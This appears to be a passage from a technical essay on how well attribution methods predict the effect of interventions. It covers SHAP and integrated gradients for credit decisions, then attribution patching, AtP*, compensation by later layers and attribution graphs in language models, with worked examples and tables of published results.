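With one feature, the score divided by the change from the baseline is the average slope between the baseline and the input. This differs from the slope at the input by at most M/2 times the distance, where M is the curvature limit. If the distance and the score are both 1, M = 1 guarantees a slope of at least 0.5, so a small increase in x raises the output. With M = 10, the error could be as large as 5, so a small increase in x could raise or lower the output. The general bound also grows with the number of features, so it may be too loose to use for an image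 with thousands of pixels.

SHAP scores show the same dependence on the class of models. Günther and colleagues prove that the scores are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. They aren't informative even for additive models built from deep trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's separate effect exactly. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can keep all of these fixed while its other outputs vary almost freely. The result for shallow trees is modest, because an explanation can be informative in this sense without showing an applicant which way to change a feature.

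### Average cases

Bilodeau and colleagues also go beyond the worst case, with a result about the average over simple polynomials. A small calculation shows what averaging can change. Let

f = a·x + b·x²

where a and b are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Instead of a single baseline, compare the input with a distribution of inputs that has mean 0 and variance 1. The score is then a·x + b·(x² − 1), and the slope is a + 2·b·x.

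| Input | Score | Slope | How often their signs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −b | a | 50% |
| x = 1 | a | a + 2b | 65% |
| x = 3 | 3a + 8b | a + 6b | 94% |

At x = 0, the score and the slope are independent, so even on average the attribution doesn't help predict the direction of the effect, although these curves have no hidden bends. At x = 3 it predicts the direction well. Accuracy also depends on the baseline: with the single baseline 0, the score at x = 1 is a + b, and its sign matches the slope's 90% of the time instead of 65%. So a simple model alone doesn't make attributions reliable, but we can't learn from a worst-case theorem how often they fail.

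### Tests on trained models

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves open whether the structure of trained models makes attributions helpful, so they ran experiments on tabular and image data, with ten retrained networks for each dataset and twenty examples. One task was recourse, finding a change to a feature that would improve the outcome. The other was deciding whether the model depends on a spurious feature, one that shouldn't affect the prediction. They conclude that, once someone has defined the task, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. These experiments address the reply that trained models may be better behaved, because nobody constructed the networks to defeat the methods.

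In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested attributions on lending. US law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, and lenders typically choose these by ranking features with methods such as SHAP. For a logistic regression on one credit dataset, HELOC, the researchers found that only 22.7% of SHAP explanations contained at least one feature that could lead to approval if the applicant changed it alone.

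The log odds in a logistic regression are linear, so the theorem's construction can't explain this failure. A feature may score highly even though the applicant can't change it, like age, or can't change it enough to cross the approval threshold. For some applicants, no single change would be enough, so no list of features would pass the test.

In an example adapted from the paper, a bank's model approves applicants only if they are under 60 and have at least $60,000 in savings. A quarter of applicants in the data meet both conditions, so the average output is 0.25. For an applicant over 60 with less than $60,000 in savings, the output is 0, and the marginal Shapley values are −0.125 each for age and savings. If the bank listed savings as a reason, the applicant might save for years and still be refused because of their age.

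Attribution scores also differed from measured effects in a test inside a language model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained two classifiers, called probes, to recognise positive and negative film reviews from these features, and scored each feature by its contribution to the probes' output. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful".

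The table gives the rank correlation between scores and measured effects, first for their size and then for their signed values.

| Probe and score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP or integrated gradients | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Non-linear probe, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Non-linear probe, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

The slope of a linear probe, which is its weight, predicted the direction of an effect better than the contributions did, but the contributions predicted its size better. The contributions did poorly on direction partly because a linear probe's signed SHAP scores depend on distances from the average and nearly cancel over many examples. SHAP scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than averaged scores, but the correlations were still only about 0.1.

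On the non-linear probe, the correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and slope times input were 0.42 to 0.80, far higher than their correlations with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them predicts the effect of changing an input.

However, the scores explain the probes, while the effects are changes in GPT-2's own output, so a score could describe its probe perfectly and still fail this test. The results are good evidence against using a probe's attributions to predict how the language model will respond, but they don't show how well the same methods would predict changes in the probe.

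### Asking the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this instead of using an attribution once the question is clearly defined. For recourse, a user can run the model on each of a set of permitted changes and check whether any gives the desired output. For a spurious feature, a user can vary it over the relevant range and check whether the output changes.

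By one estimate, querying the model takes roughly 20,000 evaluations in one case, about as many as Baseline Shapley needs for two random orders of the pixels in a 100 × 100 image. Querying therefore doesn't necessarily take more computation than an attribution, though it takes far more than a gradient.

The number of values we need to test depends on how quickly the output can change. Suppose we want to know whether the output goes above some target as a feature varies over a range of length 1. If the slope is never steeper than 10, an output that exceeds the target by 0.1 at some point must stay above it for at least 0.01 on either side. Testing 51 evenly spaced values, including both ends of the range, is then certain to find this peak. If we choose the values at random and the peak is at the end of the range, only one side of it lies inside, so each value has a 1% chance of landing on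 it and we need about 300 values for a 95% chance of finding it.

Querying also requires an assumption, namely a limit on the slope. Without one, the output could spike between any two test points, so a finite number of queries would also fail in the worst case. The number of runs also grows quickly when several features change together. Testing every combination of 51 values per feature takes 2,601 runs for two features and 132,651 for three.

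Cheon and colleagues use direct querying to give each feature a responsiveness score, which is the share of permitted changes to that feature that lead to approval. In one of their examples, a refused applicant is 24 years old and has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or to none would lead to approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

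The permitted changes can include side effects, such as an increase in age when account history gets longer. This makes the score closer to the effect of a real-world intervention than to that of changing a model input alone, but only to the extent that the user specifies the side effects. If every feature scores 0, either the applicant can't get approval or approval would require changing several features together. A lender should find out which is true before sending a list of reasons.

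An applicant who can't run the model can't do any of this, but the lender can, and it could send the applicant the results instead of a SHAP ranking.

### What contribution scores were for

Another reply to the theorem is that contribution methods are not meant to predict local response. A score of 0 is correct for both functions in the first table if the question is how much the output changed between x = 0 and x = 1. Sarpong and Commey similarly describe marginal Shapley values as concerning what happens when a feature is forced to its baseline value.

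This argument supports the definition of the scores, and experiments on recourse can't refute it because they test a different question. But it doesn't justify lenders' use of the scores to tell people what to change. When features interact, as in the first loan example, the scores don't even predict the effect of resetting one feature to its baseline.

Some researchers have adapted the method to measure local effects. *VARSHAP* (2025) applies the Shapley formula to the variance of the output when features vary around the input. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions and the features vary independently, each feature's score is the variance of its own function. In a linear model, that is the feature's squared weight times its variance. Such a score can distinguish a feature that affects the output near the input from one that doesn't. But it doesn't show whether increasing the feature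 raises or lowers the output, so the two functions in the first table, which are negatives of each other, still get the same score.

Combining attributions for many inputs can also support a conclusion that one attribution can't. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) studied the practice of dropping features whose absolute SHAP values have a low average over a dataset. They constructed a function on ring-shaped data that clearly depends on a feature whose marginal SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. Marginal SHAP values also depend on the function's values off the ring, which the researchers chose to cancel the feature's effect.

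Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the inputs include combinations that don't occur in reality. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for all such combinations, the function doesn't depend on that feature for any of them, so it is safe to discard. They prove a similar result for averages that are small but not zero, and for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation.

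The test can lead you to keep features that are unnecessary on real data. If x2 always equals x1 in the real data, the function 10·x1 − 9·x2 reduces to x1, so x2 isn't needed, but it will still have large scores on the shuffled data. A low average score justifies dropping a feature, but a high one doesn't prove that the feature is needed or show whether to increase or decrease it.

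## Gradients as substitutes for interventions inside language models

Researchers who study how language models work ask how the output would change if one of the model's internal values were different. They can measure this exactly by changing the value and running the model again, but a large model has billions of internal values, so they often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Because they can check any one estimate against the measured effect, language models are a good place to test how well sensitivity predicts the effect of an intervention.

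A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The value of any of these components on a particular prompt is called its activation.

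### Activation patching

Activation patching copies one activation from one run of the model into another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A second prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". We run the model on both prompts, then run it on the second prompt again with one activation replaced by its value from the first. The effect of the patch is the change in the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John"). If copying one attention head's output switches the answer, that output carries the information about who receives the bag.

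Activation patching is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The model's program specifies the causal graph, so nobody has to guess it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

We can also copy an activation in the other direction, from the second prompt into the first, to test whether it is necessary for the answer rather than sufficient. The two tests can give different results if two heads are redundant, as the two problems are under the OR rule for loan applications.

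Each patch takes a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let a be an activation on the prompt we run, a′ its value on the other prompt, and M(a) the output as a function of this activation, with the rest of the input fixed. The exact effect of the patch is M(a′) − M(a). Slope times change is accurate for a small change, so

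M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · M′(a)

If the activation is a list of numbers, such as a head's output, we do this for each number and add the results. One run on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every slope. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that this method is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

Like integrated gradients, the formula multiplies a slope by the change from a baseline, but it uses only the slope at one end of the path. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as a single head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends it for generating hypotheses to test by other means. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used the same approximation to search for circuits, the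 parts of a network responsible for a particular task. They got better results than earlier automated methods.

### Two ways the estimate fails

The first failure is saturation. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. To calculate the weights, the head compares a vector called a query with a vector called a key for each token. If only one key changes, the weight of its token is

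1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s measures how well the key matches the query compared with the other keys. This curve rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends.

Suppose s is 6 on the first prompt and −2 on the second. Patching the key from the second prompt into the first lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. If we patch in the other direction, the slope at −2 is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.84, which is close to the true change of 0.88. The accuracy of the estimate can therefore depend on which prompt we start from.

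The second failure occurs when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Suppose a patch adds 10 to the output through one path and subtracts 9 through another, for a total effect of 1. If the slopes overstate the second effect by 10%, the estimate for that path is −9.9 and the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues identified both failures and proposed a corrected method, AtP*. They were mainly concerned with important components that receive low scores. Patching a high-scoring component shows whether it is important, but finding an important component that the method missed could require patching every component.

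To handle saturation, AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly after changing a query or key, and uses slopes only for the rest of the network. In the example above, it would start from the correct change of −0.88. The recalculation takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

To reduce cancellation, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −9.9, the estimate is 10, so the average is no longer close to zero.

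Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many runs each method needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by patching. Ordinary attribution patching needed fewer runs than all the other approaches, including patching components in random order, in fixed blocks and in random groups. AtP* found important components that the ordinary version had ranked far too low.

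On a prompt about cities and countries, the saturation fix produced most of the improvement for attention components. The cancellation fix greatly improved the ranking of three neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so the fix helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts. They recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons in that setting.

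AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the low-scoring components to put an upper limit on the undetected effects. They evaluated how well AtP* ranks components, not how accurately it estimates the size of each effect.

### The size of the errors

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error in attribution patching's estimates of the size of each component's effect. For each prompt, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this error was between 7% and 69%.

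They also tested a correction for curvature, which adds half the second derivative times the square of the change. In the attention example, this moves the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10, because the curve is nearly straight as well as nearly flat at s = 6. A better version splits the change into several steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one. The table compares these corrections with integrated gradients along the path from a to a′. "Names" is the John and Mary task, and "facts" is a test of factual recall.

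| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |

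In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. When only one component changes, completeness implies that integrated gradients approaches the exact effect of the patch as the number of steps grows. But for facts in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients and the five-step correction agreed closely and were both off by about 40%, which suggests that something other than too few steps caused the error.

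Integrated gradients and the one-step correction would also take more computation than an exact patch, which needs one forward run. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for ten steps of integrated gradients and two for the one-step correction. A faster version of integrated gradients changes all the components together, so the same few passes cover all of them, but it measures each component's slope while the others are changing too.

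Attribution patching ranks components better than it estimates their effects. On the names task in GPT-2, it identified 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects. It ranked the head with the 7th-largest true effect 27th, because its estimate of that effect was 4.4 times too small.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to a change, not to the changed component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A fix for one saturated unit, such as AtP*'s, therefore can't remove all of the error. Other researchers have changed the backward pass. RelP, for example, replaces gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation. GIM modifies how gradients pass through attention. It was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons, but its designers intended it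 for finding connections between components, not for scoring components.

### Adding a few exact measurements

Patching a component exactly gives its true effect, and therefore the error in its estimate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use these errors to correct the estimates for other components. On a single prompt, many errors have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of neurons, some with high estimates and some with low ones, and adds the median error to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons. It uses the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

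With 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17–26%, compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the reduction was 14–18%. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the results got worse in eight of nine settings.

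Errors can also recur across prompts. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75–79% for factual recall. But on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, they raised the error by 52%, probably because the researchers had measured each head on atypical prompts.

Other studies from 2026 also find that agreement depends on the model and the task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines models that control robots from images and written instructions. Attribution patching and activation patching had a rank correlation of 0.97 in GR00T N1.7, but attribution patching failed to capture the size of the effects in π0.5.

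*ICE* (2026) tests scores for input tokens by deleting the tokens. In 18 of 56 settings with English text, the scores did worse than chance, and most of these cases used gradients. Gradient scores were often highest for function words at the start of a sentence. However, gradients aren't meant to predict the effect of a change as large as deleting a word.

### When later layers compensate

An exact intervention can also mislead about what a component does, because other components may respond to the change. The total effect of removing a component is its direct effect, measured with all later components held at their original values, plus the indirect effect of those components' responses.

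Suppose the output is a + b, where a is the activation of one component, b is the activation of a later one, and a = 5. In the first network in the table, b is a backup that becomes active only when a falls below 4. In the second, b is a counterweight that always cancels 80% of a.

| | Backup: b = ReLU(4 − a) | Counterweight: b = −0.8·a |
|---|---|---|
| Output when a = 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Output when a = 0 | 4 | 0 |
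| Direct effect of removing a | −5 | −5 |
| Indirect effect | +4 | +4 |
| Total effect | −1 | −1 |
| Estimate from attribution patching | −5 | −1 |

Someone who sees only the total effect could conclude in both cases that *a* hardly matters. Attribution patching estimates the total effect correctly for the counterweight but not for the backup, because the backup is inactive at *a* = 5 and has a slope of zero there.

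In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation of this kind in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that required factual knowledge, replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's original answer. After they replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, the direct contribution of layer 20 increased. For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct effect on the logit was larger than the total effect of replacing its output. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network, so it hadn't learned to compensate by practicing with missing parts.

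Removing one component doesn't show whether another is a backup or a counterweight, since the totals in the table are the same. A smaller change can distinguish them. If a falls from 5 to 4, the backup stays at 0 but the counterweight rises by 0.8. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used this idea to study how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons' activations in stages from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how later units responded.

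Of 81 later units, 68 responded with a slope reliably different from zero. Straight lines fitted to three stages predicted the stages in between fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of the 68 units, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the original signal, and 16 reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is usually an opposing influence that was present all along. This would help attribution patching, since a slope includes a counterweight's response. But the evidence comes mostly from one task, and the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so other kinds of compensation may be common elsewhere.

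*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing a whole circuit and measuring the remaining components again. Some components that had seemed weak became important, so no single list of scores can describe the model both with and without the circuit.

Direct effects can be just as misleading as total effects. *reward-lens* (2026) compares the two in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In the Skywork reward model, the last MLP layer made the largest direct contribution to the helpfulness score, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP layer had the largest effect, although its direct contribution was unremarkable. The average rank correlation between the two measures in this model was −0.26. Early layers affect the score mostly through later layers, so their direct contributions don't measure how much the score depends on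 them.

### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

The effect of removing a component also depends on what replaces it. Suppose an activation is 5 on this prompt and 3 on another, and averages 4 over the data. Zeroing it changes it by −5, swapping in the value from the other prompt by −2, and using the average by −1.

These changes measure different things, as different baselines for an input do. Zeroing shows what happens if the component adds nothing, which may never occur in normal use. Averaging removes what is specific to this prompt, while swapping isolates the difference between two prompts. In the John and Mary example, swapping can't reveal the components that detect that the answer should be a name, because they do the same thing on both prompts. Ahmad and colleagues treat all three changes as different doses of one intervention, where the doses from zeroing and averaging vary from prompt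 to prompt.

### Attribution graphs

Scores for separate components don't show how the components work together. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic draw the steps behind one prediction as an attribution graph. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts, so the researchers first train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using units that are easier to interpret. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few of these units are active at once. Replacing the MLPs with this network gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded easy predictions.

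To explain a particular prompt, the researchers add a fixed error term to the replacement for the part of each MLP's output that the units fail to reproduce. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors in each layer. The adjusted replacement has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may calculate that output differently and so respond differently to changes.

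The weight of an edge from one unit to another is

edge weight = activation of the source · strength of the connection

If the source has an activation of 2 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, the edge weight is 1. The connection strength is the slope of the target's input with respect to the source, so the edge weight is slope times activation, with a baseline of zero. The weights of all the edges into a unit add up to its input. Everything between the two units is frozen or linear in the replacement model, so if no other units change, removing the source lowers the target's input by exactly 1. The slope therefore gives the exact direct effect in that model, but not in the original.

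Freezing attention also leaves out part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why attention went to that word, which is the more interesting step.

### Checking the graphs in the original model

The researchers checked their graphs by changing the activity of units and adding the result to the original model. For the problem 36 + 59, a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path that calculates the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they reversed the activity of the units for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the same tens digit. This fits the graph, but reversing the units for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

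Ameisen and colleagues point out that such experiments are almost certain to confirm direct edges, because the experiments also freeze attention and use the same linear connections. A more informative test is whether the effects continue along the path. If a graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, the test is to suppress A and measure how C changes.

Across 20 prompts, one unit's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first unit. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which units matter to each other. But both measures ignore signs, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs correctly distinguish activation from suppression.

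The researchers also made the same changes in the adjusted replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew with each layer, especially in the size of the changes. To alter the original model's answer, the researchers often had to reverse a unit's activity instead of setting it to zero. They suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

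*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also tests attributions in the original models. The researchers compared two versions of a prompt and copied activations from one to the other at the tokens with high attribution scores. This recovered 16% of the difference between the two versions in Gemma-4-E4B and 19% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Across their tests, high-scoring tokens recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as the same number of random tokens. The scores therefore identified tokens that matter, but patching them left most of the difference unexplained.
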